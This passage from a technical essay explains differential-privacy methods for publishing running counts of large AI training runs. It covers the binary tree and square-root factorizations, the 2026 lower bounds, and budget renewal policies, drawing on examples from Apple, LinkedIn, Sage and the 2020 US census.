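If the agency sums noisy counts instead, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of only s, and the total after t quarters has a standard deviation of √t·s. This rises from s in the first quarter to 6.3s in the fortieth, so summing noisy counts is better than fresh noise in every quarter except the last, when the two are equal. With 120 monthly reports, both methods end at 11s.

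### The binary tree on eight quarters

The 2010 solution, now known as the binary tree mechanism, is a compromise between these designs. It adds each run to a few partial sums and computes each total from a few partial sums.

For a series of eight quarters, the agency groups the quarters into 15 overlapping blocks: the eight single quarters, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the halves 1–4 and 5–8, and the whole period 1–8. When a block is complete, the agency counts the runs in it, adds noise once, and keeps the noisy count permanently. To publish a running total, it adds the noisy counts for the largest blocks that exactly cover the quarters so far.

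| Total after quarter | Blocks in the total | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0s |
| 2 | 1–2 | 2.0s |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 2.8s |
| 4 | 1–4 | 2.0s |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 2.8s |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 2.8s |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 3.5s |
| 8 | 1–8 | 2.0s |

A run that starts in quarter 3 belongs to the blocks 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. Every run belongs to exactly one block of each size, and there are four sizes, so each block needs noise of √4·s, or 2s. The quarter's number in binary gives the blocks in its total. Seven is 4 + 2 + 1, so the seventh total needs a block of four quarters, a block of two and a single quarter. Doubling the length of the series adds only one block size, so the number of blocks that a run belongs to, and the largest number that a total needs, grow with the logarithm of the number of reports.

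Eight quarters are too few for the tree to help. Its worst total has noise of 3.5s, compared with 2.8s from summing eight noisy counts. With Gaussian noise, the tree does better from 21 reports onward.

Over forty quarters, the agency can complete blocks of six sizes (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 quarters), so each block needs noise of √6·s. The noisiest total comes after quarter 31, when the agency must add five blocks (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) and the noise is √5 × √6 × s, or 5.5s. After quarter 32, a single block covers the whole period and the noise drops to 2.4s.

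A statistical agency would find this awkward to explain. *Constant matters* (Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2022) gives the more serious example of a smartwatch that monitors a heart patient. Whether the watch sends an emergency signal could depend on whether the number of readings so far is a power of two or one less than a power of two.

### Writing the running total as two matrices

All three designs add noise to some set of sums and then combine the noisy sums into totals. Matrix factorization is the general form. Let x be the list of quarterly counts, and let A be the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Then Ax is the list of running totals. The agency picks two matrices L and R whose product LR is A, and proceeds in three steps:

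1. It computes Rx, a list of weighted sums of the quarterly counts.
2. It adds independent Gaussian noise z to each of these sums.
3. It multiplies the result by L and publishes L(Rx + z).

Because LR = A, the published list equals Ax + Lz: the true totals plus noise. Only Rx involves the filings, so the multiplication by L is post-processing. One run changes one entry of x by 1, and hence changes Rx by one column of R. If the length of a row or column means the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then

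worst noise = s × (length of the longest column of R) × (length of the longest row of L).

Adding fresh noise to every total corresponds to R = A, with L as the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Summing noisy counts swaps the two, so R is the identity and L = A. In the binary tree, R has one row for each block, with ones for the quarters that the block covers. The problem is then to find a factorization of A that keeps both the columns of R and the rows of L short.

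Fichtenberger and colleagues give one in which L and R are the same matrix. Its entries come from the sequence

f(0) = 1, f(k) = f(k − 1) · (2k − 1)/(2k),

which begins 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16. The entry in row i and column j is f(i − j) on and below the diagonal, and zero above it. For four quarters, the matrices are:

```
A =  1  0  0  0        L = R =  1     0    0    0
     1  1  0  0                 1/2   1    0    0
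     1  1  1  0                 3/8   1/2  1    0
     1  1  1  1                 5/16  3/8  1/2  1
```

The first three weighted sums are y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + ½x₁ and y₃ = x₃ + ½x₂ + ⅜x₁. The third row of L combines them into the third total, y₃ + ½y₂ + ⅜y₁. In this total, x₃ appears once, x₂ appears ½ + ½ times and x₁ appears ⅜ + ¼ + ⅜ times, so each quarter counts exactly once.

This is the square-root factorization. The numbers f(k) are the coefficients of the power series of (1 − u)^(−1/2). Squaring that series gives 1/(1 − u) = 1 + u + u² + …, whose coefficients are all ones, matching the ones in A. Fichtenberger and colleagues note that the factorization appears in a 1977 work by Bennett.

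The zeros above the diagonal allow the agency to compute each total from the quarters it has already seen. Some other factorizations produce smaller errors in theory but need data from future quarters.

The noise in the total after quarter t is z_t + ½z_{t−1} + ⅜z_{t−2} + …, so each draw starts at full weight and slowly fades, to a weight of 0.18 after ten quarters. If an agency sums noisy counts instead, every draw keeps its full weight, so the error keeps growing.

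Since L and R are equal, the worst noise is s times the sum of f(k)². For forty reports, this sum is 2.24. (The closed formula that Fichtenberger and colleagues give as an upper bound comes to 2.10, which is slightly too low for a series this short.) The noise grows smoothly from 1.5s for the first total to 2.24s for the last, without the tree's jumps.

### Quarterly or monthly reports

The table compares the worst noise in the example series when the protected unit is one run and the total ρ is the same for every design.

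| Method | 40 quarterly totals | 120 monthly totals |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every total | 6.3s | 11s |
| Sum of noisy counts | 6.3s | 11s |
| Binary tree | 5.5s | 6.5s |
| Square-root factorization | 2.24s | 2.59s |

With the square-root factorization, publishing monthly instead of quarterly would make the totals timelier and increase the worst noise by only 16 percent, compared with 73 percent for either simple design.

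For ρ = 0.2, the largest standard deviation is about 10 runs with either simple design, 8.7 with the tree and 3.5 with the square-root factorization. In Epoch AI's median projection, roughly 170 models cross the 10^26 threshold between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030. A quarterly series that began in 2027 would show that total to within about six runs 95 percent of the time, and an error of that size, about 4 percent, would not mislead anyone about the trend.

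The factorization is less accurate than noisy quarterly counts for readers who subtract one total from the next to get the new runs in a quarter. The difference between neighboring totals has noise of 1.7s, compared with s for a noisy quarterly count. For a full year's runs, the noise is 2.2s, compared with 2s for the sum of four quarterly counts. An agency whose readers mostly want recent activity should therefore publish noisy counts and let readers add them up, while one that cares about the cumulative total should use the factorization. Monthly differences would be almost useless in the first years. At ρ = 0.2, they would have noise of nearly three runs, while fewer than two new runs a month are likely at the 2026 rate.

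Much of the demand for better methods has come from machine learning, where a company adds up many small updates from users' devices. Henzinger, Upadhyay and Upadhyay (2022) report in *Almost Tight Error Bounds on Differentially Private Continual Counting* that Google used the binary tree to train a next-word prediction model on private user data. They show that, for very long series, the square-root factorization has a mean squared error about ten times smaller than the tree's. For forty reports, the error is smaller by a factor of about 3.5. Speed also matters in these systems. Pagh and Sejer (2026), in *A Fast Gaussian Mechanism under Continual Observation, with Applications*, found a way to generate any single noise value of a Gaussian binary tree in constant time. An agency with forty totals doesn't need the faster method, because a spreadsheet is fast enough.

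### Without a delta

Some agencies may want pure differential privacy, a guarantee with δ = 0, which Laplace noise provides. This requirement changes the ranking of the methods. If a run touches six blocks rather than one, each block needs √6 times as much noise under ρ but six times as much under pure differential privacy.

For forty reports with a total budget of ε, the largest standard deviation of any total is about 57/ε with fresh noise on every total, 19/ε with the plain binary tree, 15/ε with the square-root factorization, and 8.9/ε with a sum of noisy counts. The sum of noisy counts has about half the error of the plain tree, which does not become the more accurate of the two until a series has about 900 reports.

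The worst variance over n reports grows as a constant times log₂³(n)/ε². Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026), in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization*, trace how researchers have lowered this constant from 2, its value for the plain binary tree. Giving each node many branches instead of two, and sometimes subtracting a block instead of adding several, reduces it to 0.23. Averaging several such estimates reduces it to 0.12. Arkhipov and Kalinin reach 0.078, about 25 times better than the binary tree, by having a computer search for a good factorization of a small matrix and then extending it to any length by a fixed rule. They also prove that no factorization made only of zeros and ones, as the tree is, can have a constant below 0.168.

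With n = 40, their formula suggests a worst standard deviation of about 3.4/ε, much lower than the simple sum's. But it leaves out terms that are negligible only in long series and could be large at forty reports. An agency considering the method would have to construct the matrices for its own series and calculate the error directly.

Laplace noise may also look better than it is. Suppose an agency wants to advertise ε = 2.9 for a quarterly series. If it adds Laplace noise to each count and sums the results, the forty-quarter total has a standard deviation of 3.1 runs. The square-root factorization with Gaussian noise gives 3.5 at the same ε, with δ = 10^−6. The simplest method therefore appears more accurate, and the agency has no δ to explain. For 120 monthly reports, the order reverses, with standard deviations of 5.3 for Laplace noise and 4.1 for Gaussian.

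The average privacy loss, however, is about 2.0 in the Laplace design and 0.2 in the Gaussian one, although both have the same ε. The rival in the earlier example knows every run but one and starts out 50 percent sure of that one. If the run did happen, Laplace noise at ε = 2.9 raises the rival's belief to 95 percent half of the time. In the Gaussian design, an average noise draw raises it to only about 55 percent. Companies choosing between two such designs should ask for ρ as well as ε.

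### The lower bounds of 2026

For sixteen years, no known method had error that grew more slowly than the binary tree's, and nobody could prove that slower growth was impossible. Under pure differential privacy, the tree's expected largest error across a series of n totals grows like log² n. The best lower bound, from Dwork and colleagues' 2010 paper, grew only like log n.

In July 2026, Konstantina Bairaktari and Kasper Green Larsen proved that the largest error must grow at least as fast as log^(3/2) n. This matches the tree with Gaussian noise when δ is a small constant, but it left a gap for pure differential privacy. In September, Charlie Harrison and Ethan Leeman of Google posted a proof of a log² n bound, which closed the gap. Upadhyay (2026), in *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting*, credits the proof to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and supplies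 several steps that the first version omitted. At about the same time, Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, reached the same bound with a different argument.

The November version of Google's *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) goes further, giving matching bounds for every δ up to 1/4 and for three measures of error, including the average squared error that matters in machine learning. Harrison and Leeman write that they started from Bairaktari and Larsen's first solution and worked interactively with GPT-6 Astra and several of Google's Gemini models.

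The proof that Upadhyay explains turns accurate totals into a successful attack:

- Take a random sequence of zeros and ones, and repeat each entry k times to form a long stream. Secretly choose one of these groups of k entries, and make a second stream in which that group is flipped.
- The attacker sees the published totals for the original stream and the true totals for the flipped one, and subtracts one from the other. Before the secret group, the difference consists only of the publisher's noise. After it, the difference also contains a constant step of size k, up or down.
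- To find the step, the attacker splits the stream into four equal parts and compares the typical difference in parts 1 and 3, and in parts 2 and 4. This singles out two of the four parts as likelier to contain the step. The attacker repeats the comparison inside smaller and smaller parts.
- A score records how often the true location was among the likelier parts. It falls exponentially with the number of misses.

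If the totals are accurate, there are few misses and the expected score is high. But the two streams differ in k entries, so privacy limits the expected score to at most e^(kε) times what it would be if the publisher had used the flipped stream, plus a small term for δ. With the flipped stream, the difference contains no step, and the attacker has a one-in-two chance of being right at each level. The totals can be both accurate and private only if the noise is large enough, and calculating the minimum noise gives the bound.

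Bairaktari and colleagues show that their bounds hold even if the publisher knows the entire stream in advance, as do Harrison and Leeman. The difficulty comes from answering many overlapping questions, so publishing all forty totals together at the end of the decade would not change how the error grows.

### What optimality means for forty reports

A method is asymptotically optimal if no other method's error grows more slowly as the series gets longer, ignoring constant factors. For an agency with a short series, constant factors matter more than the growth rate. The tree with Laplace noise is now known to be asymptotically optimal under pure differential privacy, but at forty reports it has twice the noise of the simple sum.

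The proofs don't show which method is best at this length either. Harrison and Leeman's theorem assumes that the number of reports, multiplied by the larger of ε and δ, is at least e^5500, a number with 2,389 digits, and its constant is about 4 × 10^−15. They chose these values to keep the proof simple, and the true ones are surely far less extreme, but the theorem doesn't apply to a series of forty or 120 reports. An older bound by Henzinger and colleagues covers series of any length when δ is small. At ε = 1 and forty reports, it rules out only a typical error below 0.03 runs, and no one expected an error that small.

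The useful limits for a short series apply only to matrix factorization with Gaussian noise, but they have exact constants. Fichtenberger and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Mathias that puts the worst noise of the best possible factorization for forty reports between 1.70s and 2.16s. An inequality that Henzinger and colleagues use raises the lower figure to 1.90s. The square-root factorization has a worst noise of 2.24s, so a better factorization could reduce it by at most 15 percent. An agency therefore has little reason to wait for a better algorithm of this kind and should instead spend its time choosing ρ and the protected unit.

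### When the protected unit is a company

All these gains depend on each protected unit affecting only one quarter's count. They disappear if the agency wants to hide a company's whole history and the company starts a run every quarter.

Removing such a company would lower the total after forty quarters by 40. Even if the agency published only that total in ten years, it would need noise of 40s. No algorithm that adds Gaussian noise under the same ρ can avoid this requirement, because it comes from the size of the change, not the number of reports.

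Here the simple sum of noisy counts is more accurate than the binary tree and the square-root factorization, which are otherwise better methods. With the simple sum, the company changes each of the forty counts by 1, so each count needs noise of √40·s, and the final total has noise of √40 × √40 × s = 40s, exactly the minimum. At ρ = 0.2, that is a standard deviation of 63 runs. In the binary tree, the company changes each block by as many runs as the block has quarters: 1 in each single quarter, 2 in each pair, and so on up to 32 in the largest block. The square root of the sum of the squares of these changes is 46, so each block needs noise of 46s, and the total after quarter 31, which adds five blocks, has noise of 103s. The square-root factorization has noise of 48s.

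Dwork and colleagues had already proved in 2010 that no reasonably accurate algorithm can protect a user's whole history if that user can cause many large increases in the published value. The error grows with the number of increases multiplied by their size, which for this company is forty times one.

If the agency protects only a company's activity in one quarter, with a limit of four runs, the square-root factorization's worst noise for quarterly totals is 9s.

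### Counting companies instead of runs

An agency might also want to publish how many different companies have ever trained a model above 10^26 operations. Distinct counts like this one are harder to produce than sums. The agency can add up quarterly counts of runs to get a total, but adding up the number of active companies in each quarter would count returning companies more than once. It has to check the filings to see which companies are new. Because it can't derive the figure from noisy numbers it has already published, the figure needs its own share of the privacy budget.

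Removing one run can change the figures for two quarters. If the agency removes a company's first run, the company enters the count later, with its second run, so the number of new companies falls by one in one quarter and rises by one in another.

Once the agency has done this bookkeeping, however, it can protect the number of companies that have ever trained such a model with much less noise than the total number of runs. A company enters the count once and never leaves, however many runs it makes, so removing its entire history removes only one entry. The square-root factorization can therefore protect ten years of a company's activity with noise of 2.24s, compared with at least 40s for the total number of runs. At ρ = 0.2, this still means an error of three or four companies. That is too much while only a handful of companies train at this scale, but it would be tolerable if there were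 fifty.

The number of companies currently training a large model is much harder to protect, because a company can leave the count and come back. Andersson and colleagues, who study counts that can fall as well as rise, note that a single change in the data can then alter the difference between consecutive reports as many times as there are reports. Their method for runs in progress, which uses the square-root factorization, also works here. Its error grows with the square root of k, the largest number of times that one company can enter or leave, and is about a quarter of that of earlier tree-based methods. For forty quarterly reports, the worst noise is at most 2.24s × √k, while fresh noise on every report gives 6.3s however often companies enter or leave. The factorization therefore has the better guarantee only if no company enters or leaves the count more than seven times in ten years.

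## Fixed horizons and renewing budgets

Official statistics rarely have an end date. If an agency promises companies in 2027 that their total privacy loss will not exceed a ρ of 0.5, it has to say whether that limit applies for ten years, for one year, or for as long as the series lasts. For a company that starts a run every quarter, a budget that must last ten years requires noise with a standard deviation of 6.3 runs in each quarterly count. If the agency restores the budget every January, a standard deviation of 2 runs is enough.

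Agencies with very different policies could therefore advertise the same number:

| Policy | What the agency limits | Whom or what it protects | How long the promise lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cap | The total loss from all reports | A company's whole history | Permanently, but reports stop at a fixed date |
| No known last report | The total loss, however many reports follow | In practice, one training run | Permanently |
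| Calendar renewal | The loss from one year's reports | A company, one year at a time | One year, then the limit resets |
| Renewal by new data | The loss from all uses of one quarter's filings | A company's activity in that quarter | Permanently |
| Sliding window | The loss from any few consecutive reports | A company's activity in any stretch of that length | Permanently |
| Gradual expiration | A loss that may grow as data age | One training run | Permanently, but the protection weakens |

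### A cap for the whole series

Suppose a company starts at most one run per quarter, and the agency publishes each quarter's count with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To protect the company's whole ten-year history, the agency must add up the ρ of all forty reports. Each has ρ = 1/(2σ²), so the total is 20/σ². Setting this equal to 0.5 gives σ = √40, or about 6.3 runs. At δ = 10^−6, this guarantee corresponds to an ε of about 5.8.

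With this noise, 95 percent of the published counts would fall within about 12 runs of the true count. The expected counts per quarter are only about five runs in 2026 and an average of 17 over the following three years. A reader would learn almost nothing from a published count of 11, because the true count could easily be anywhere from zero to 23.

The agency could add noise of only 2 runs per report, but it would then use up its whole ten-year budget in four reports. Publishing annual counts instead wouldn't help either. The company can change an annual count by four, so ten annual counts need noise of 12.6 runs each, the same as the noise in the sum of four quarterly counts.

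A lifetime cap still has an advantage for companies, because they can calculate in advance the most that the series will ever reveal about them. It could also suit a later period if companies start several hundred such runs per quarter, because an error of 12 would then hardly matter.

### When nobody knows the last report

If the reports have no end date, the agency cannot give each one the same share of a lifetime cap, because the shares would eventually add up to more than the cap. Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* (2014) that protecting a user's entire history in an endless series would take an infinite amount of noise.

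The agency can delay the problem by giving each year a smaller share than the last. For example, it could give year k a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget, which gives a half, then a sixth, then a twelfth. These fractions never add up to more than 1. With a total ρ of 0.5, the noise in each quarterly count would be 2.8 runs in the first year and 21 in the tenth. The statistics would become less accurate every year, even though people usually want a long series more than a short one.

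The problem is much smaller when the protected unit is a single run. In a series of quarterly counts, each run appears in only one report, so the agency does not need a horizon. It does need one for a running total, because the noise in the square-root factorization depends on the planned number of reports. One run changes the agency's weighted sums by an amount that depends on the sum of f(k)² over the whole series. The f(k)² terms shrink roughly like 1/(πk), so their sum grows without limit as the series gets longer.

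The older solution is to restart the algorithm with a longer horizon each time the previous one ends. Chan and colleagues used this doubling method to extend their binary tree to endless series. An agency could do the same with the factorization, running it for one quarter, then two, four, eight, and so on. When each stretch ends, the agency keeps its last noisy total and adds it to all later ones. Each training run belongs to only one stretch, so every stretch can use the full budget. But the errors from completed stretches add up. If s is the noise that a single release would need, the fortieth total has noise of 3.9s, compared with 2.24s if the agency had known from the start that it would publish forty reports. The noise also jumps at each restart, for example from 3.4s to 3.7s between quarters 31 and 32.

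*Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (Jacobsen and Fawaz, 2025) avoids the restarts. It multiplies the entries of R by a factor that shrinks very slowly, roughly like 1/√(log k) with an even slower correction. The factor shrinks just fast enough for the sum of the squared entries to converge, so a fixed amount of noise can protect a run forever. The entries of L grow to compensate, and the product LR still gives the running totals. With well-chosen parameters, the variance stays below twice that of the square-root factorization for up to 2^32 (about four billion) reports, which means the standard deviation of the noise is at most 41 percent higher.

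In November 2026, Jacobsen and Fawaz corrected a numerical integration mistake that had made the original programs for their experiments provide weaker privacy than intended. An agency could easily miss a similar error in its own software, because readers can't tell from the published figures that the noise was slightly too small.

For a quarterly series, a simpler solution is to choose a horizon too distant to matter in practice. If the agency set up the square-root factorization for 400 quarterly reports, enough for a century, the noise in the fortieth total would be 2.6s, only 15 percent more than with a horizon of forty. Even the four-hundredth total would have noise of 3.0s. The special methods for endless series are useful mainly for systems that publish millions of updates.

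### Renewal by the calendar

To protect companies and still publish useful counts, an agency might restore the budget at regular intervals. The table shows the effect on the company with one run per quarter if each period has a budget of ρ = 0.5, divided equally among that period's reports. In the last column, a rival who knows everyone else's runs guesses, after ten years, whether the company started a run every quarter or none at all. Without the statistics, the rival would be right half the time.

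| Budget renews | Noise in each count (runs) | ρ after ten years | ε after ten years (δ = 10^−6) | Rival guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.3 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 69% |
| Every five years | 4.5 | 1 | 8.4 | 76% |
| Every two years | 2.8 | 2.5 | 14 | 87% |
| Every year | 2.0 | 5 | 22 | 94% |
| Every quarter | 1.0 | 20 | 53 | 99.9% |

With annual renewal, 95 percent of the reported counts fall within about four runs of the truth. That is still poor for a true count of five, but good enough for a count of 17. With quarterly renewal, 95 percent fall within two runs, so even the early reports would be fairly informative, but the company's long-term activity has almost no protection.

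The best-documented renewing budget is Apple's, which the company did not announce. In 2016, Apple said it would use differential privacy to collect data on the words and emojis that people typed, with each device adding noise before sending anything. It did not publish its privacy parameters, but Tang, Korolova and colleagues recovered them by decompiling the software, reading its configuration files and watching what it did when they typed, as they report in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017).

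Each item a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, in line with values in the research literature, but the software allowed several items per day. For the four uses Apple had announced, the daily limits on total ε were 4 for new words, 10 for links into apps, 1 for emojis and 1 for searches, or 16 in total. The device restored this budget every day and had no lifetime limit, so the permitted loss after a year was 5,840. The Mac software did not yet collect the links, so its actual daily maximum was 6.

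Unused budget also carried over. Someone who typed no emojis for twenty days and then typed twenty in ten languages would have had all twenty reported within two days. An agency should avoid carrying over unused budget. With an annual ρ of 0.5, an agency that published nothing for three years would have a ρ of 2 in the fourth year. If it spent all of this on one count, the noise would have a standard deviation of only half a run, and the rounded figure would be exactly right about two times in three.

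Apple's reports had no user or device identifiers, which may have prevented Apple from combining one person's reports over time. Tang and colleagues thought this protection deserved further study. An agency could not rely on this protection for a national count, because readers would know that consecutive figures describe the same few companies. Apple could also change the limits without telling anyone. In a test version of the next iPhone software, Tang and colleagues found that the permitted daily privacy loss had risen by at least 29.

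LinkedIn published its parameters when it began a series of monthly labor market reports in 2020. *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn’s Labor Market Insights at Scale* (Rogers, Rivera Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) describes the reports, which ranked the top employers, jobs and skills in each region and industry. The protected unit was a single hire. A hire could affect four tables of top jobs each month (for the country and the region, each with and without a breakdown by industry), and each table had an ε of 1.2. LinkedIn therefore gave a monthly guarantee of ε = 4.8 and δ = 4 × 10^−10 for top jobs, and a separate, equal guarantee for top employers.

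Each LinkedIn report covered the previous three months, so a hire in March counted in the reports for March, April and May. The ε for that hire in the job tables added up to 14.4 over the three reports, three times the advertised figure. After that, the hire dropped out of the job tables and the privacy loss stopped growing. The skills ranking used five years of data in every report. LinkedIn gave no overall guarantee for the ranking because it had first cleaned the data with a method that was not differentially private.

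LinkedIn's design would need changes to work for training runs. It left out any employer or job whose noisy count was below about 40, and a quarterly count of large training runs would probably stay below that for years.

*LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for advertisers that also restores budgets. The tool protects all of a member's data and gives each advertiser a separate budget for its queries. It keeps data for 30 days, and LinkedIn justifies restoring the budgets by assuming that the underlying data change over time. LinkedIn also assumes that advertisers do not pool their answers. Neither assumption fits public statistics on training runs, because the companies in the data hardly change, and every reader sees the same reports and can keep them forever.

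### Renewal by new data

Renewing a budget every year is dangerous if the agency keeps using old filings. Suppose that every January it publishes the number of runs from the past five years, each time with a new budget of ρ = 0.5. A run from 2027 would be counted in five reports, and its total ρ could reach 2.5.

*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) attaches the budget to the data instead. Sage is a system for companies that repeatedly train machine learning models on a growing collection of user data. It divides the data into blocks, for instance one per day, and tracks a separate budget for each. Training a model uses budget only from the blocks it needs. When a block reaches its limit, Sage retires it permanently, but new blocks arrive with full budgets.

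The proof extends the parallel composition argument to overlapping sets of data. If two versions of the data differ in only one block, any release that doesn't use that block has the same probability under both. The privacy loss of the whole system is therefore at most the largest loss of any single block, however many models the company releases.

An agency could give each quarter's filings a budget of ρ = 0.5. For the company with one run per quarter, the headline count might use 0.125 (noise of 2 runs), a regional table a year later another 0.125, and a five-year review the remaining 0.25. After that, the agency could never use those filings for public output. This fixed budget is a stricter and clearer promise than calendar renewal, but it protects only what a company did in one quarter. If the agency uses the full 0.5 on every quarter's filings, the company's ten-year ρ is 20, as in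 the last row of the table above.

Sage could also define blocks by user, which would protect a person's whole history. New budget would then come only from new users, and Lécuyer and colleagues doubt that an established company would gain them fast enough. The problem would be much worse for training runs. If each block held one AI company's filings, Sage would soon retire the leading developers' blocks, and the agency would again face a lifetime cap.

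The proof also assumes that one block's data affect later blocks only through the published results. Training runs can violate this assumption, because one run can delay the next. For running totals, Andersson and colleagues have since proved that if the noise used to hide such shifts does not depend on the data, the error must grow at least about as fast as the cube root of the number of reports.

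Sage also had far more data than an agency would. In one test, about 16,000 taxi rides arrived every hour, and Sage could release more than 15 models per day while keeping a total ε of 1 for each ride. New data brought both a new budget and enough records that the added noise had little effect. A new quarter of filings would also bring an agency a new budget, but with data from only a handful of runs.

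### Protection within a sliding window

With calendar renewal, the agency can spend one year's whole budget on the fourth-quarter report and the next year's on the first-quarter report. Both counts would have noise of only one run, and a company active in both quarters would reach a ρ of 1.0 within six months, although the agency advertised 0.5 per year.

Kellaris and colleagues closed this gap with w-event privacy, which protects everything a user does within any w consecutive reports. Formally, the two versions of the data may differ in several reports, as long as all the differences fall within a window of w consecutive reports. The publisher meets the definition if the epsilons of any w consecutive reports add up to at most ε. This is enough because the two versions are identical outside the window, and each report inside it changes the ratio of probabilities by at most the factor its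 epsilon allows.

The same rule works with ρ. For the company with one run per quarter and a budget of 0.5 per window, the noise in each count is √w runs, which is 2 runs for a one-year window, 2.8 for two years and 4.5 for five. Calendar renewal gives the same figures if the agency spends the budget evenly. An agency that spends it unevenly within calendar years can keep the sliding promise only by halving each year's budget, which raises the average noise by about 40 percent.

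The University of Salzburg's *Benchmarking w-event differential privacy mechanisms* calls w-event privacy the current gold standard for statistics that a publisher computes continuously. Much of the research concerns how to divide the budget within a window. Kellaris and colleagues proposed checking first whether the figures have changed much since the last publication. If they haven't, the publisher repeats the old figures and saves the budget for a later report. One of their two methods uses half of the available publication budget for each new release. The other saves the budget shares of skipped reports for a later release, after which it can't publish new figures for a while.

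These methods suit tables with many cells, such as the number of cars in each part of a city, because one car can barely affect the average change across the table. They do not help with a single national count, because checking whether the count has changed requires more noise than publishing it every quarter. The check also uses the data, so it needs noise with a scale of 2w/ε for a table with one cell, while publishing the count every quarter needs a scale of only w/ε.

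A later paper, *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy*, describes methods that let each user set a separate privacy requirement. On real datasets, one of these methods averaged 68 percent less error than the corresponding method from 2014. An agency could use this idea to give some developers a longer window than others, but it should probably keep their choices secret, because a company that suddenly asked for five years of protection might reveal that it was planning something.

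### Protection that weakens with age

Under all these policies, a run from 2027 has the same protection in 2036 as on the day the agency first counted it. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024) studies a weaker promise for data that become less sensitive over time, such as a visit to a place or a website, which may be more sensitive a minute later than a week later. The publisher chooses a function g that never decreases, and the privacy loss for an item that arrived d reports ago may be as large as ε·g(d).

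With this, the largest error in a running total can grow like the logarithm of the number of reports, which is slower than the square of the logarithm under ordinary pure differential privacy. The permitted privacy loss for an old item also grows only logarithmically.

Forty reports are too few to benefit from the algorithm. Its simplest version assigns Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each block of quarters used by the binary tree, and each published total includes the noise of every block that contains the current quarter. A run from the first quarter has a privacy loss of at most ε in the first report, 3ε at the end of the first year and 6ε from quarter 32 onward. The noise in the fortieth total has a standard deviation of about 3.5/ε.

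An agency could get the same noise in that total by adding up noisy quarterly counts, and every run's privacy loss would then stay at or below 2.6ε forever. Expiration would protect the first-quarter run better than this method for only three quarters, and worse for the next nine years.

The idea may be more useful for revisions. The agency could publish each quarterly count with noise of 2 runs and, three years later, publish a second figure for the same quarter with fresh noise of 1.15 runs. Readers who combined the two optimally would get an estimate with noise of one run. For the company in the example, the second figure would raise the ρ for that quarter from 0.125 to 0.5. Historians and forecasters would get better data, but rivals would have to wait three years for it.

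### Whether renewal is defensible

Critics of renewing budgets object that a budget that resets does not limit total privacy loss. Andersson and colleagues call the practice very problematic because, if the publisher reuses old data, the worst-case loss is multiplied by the number of resets. Tang and colleagues wanted Apple to set a limit for the lifetime of a device as well as a daily one.

This is true of a series that never ends, but a renewing budget still limits how fast privacy is lost. An annual ρ of 0.5 adds up to at most 5 over ten years if the agency keeps to the rule, and the agency can publish both numbers in advance. Apple's budget was objectionable mainly because it was secret and 16 per day is a very high rate. The annual budget in the example would also be objectionable if the agency advertised only the 0.5.

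Defenders reply that a permanent cap would end useful series. Lécuyer and colleagues note that with a single budget for all data, a company would have to stop using even new data it had never touched. Kellaris and colleagues find it unrealistic to expect a traffic service to shut down on a date fixed in advance. The calculations for training runs support the defenders, since with noise of 2 runs, a cap of 0.5 on a company's whole history would end the series after one year.

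Some defenders also argue that old facts become less sensitive, which is often true of commercial data. Grok-3, for example, appeared in Epoch AI's public dataset within months of its release. A guarantee that still holds in 2035 protects very little for a run that leads to a famous product. A run that failed, or that the company never announced, may stay secret for much longer, but a rival planning its products for 2035 would have little use for the exact quarter in which a competitor abandoned a run in 2027.

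A company's pattern of activity does not become outdated in the same way, because each new report adds evidence about something that is still going on. With annual renewal, a rival using the averaging attack on forty reports could estimate the company's average number of runs per quarter with a standard error of 0.32. Under a lifetime cap, the error would be 1.0, which equals the maximum number of runs the company could do in a quarter. The rival could also compare the two halves of the decade to see whether the company had sped up. With annual renewal, the error in that comparison would be 0.63, so the rival would have a fair chance of noticing a change from no runs to one every quarter.

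The argument from age therefore justifies weaker protection for individual old runs, but not for a company's whole record. At the counts expected over the next few years, no budget can both hide a decade of steady activity and keep the quarterly figures useful. An agency that chose a one-year or two-year sliding window would have to tell companies that their long-term pace will probably become known. It could do this by publishing the ten-year ρ next to each window's budget before the first company files.

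## How the Census Bureau chose epsilon for the 2020 census

The calculations so far assume a budget, but an agency has to choose one, and no theorem determines the right size. The best-documented choice by a public body is the one the US Census Bureau made for the 2020 census, which counted 331 million people. The Bureau tested its new system in 2018 with ε = 0.25. It published the first detailed tables in August 2021 with ε = 19.61, and later tables from the same census used a far larger ε.

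### The attack on the 2010 tables

Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's data. From 1990 to 2010, its main protection was swapping, in which staff exchanged the records of some households between small areas and kept the rate secret. Between 2016 and 2018, the Bureau tested this protection by attacking its own tables. In the workshop proceedings *2020 Census Data Products* (National Academies, 2020), Philip Leclerc of the Bureau compared the work to a giant Sudoku puzzle. Each published table rules out some combinations of people in a block, and with enough tables few combinations remain.

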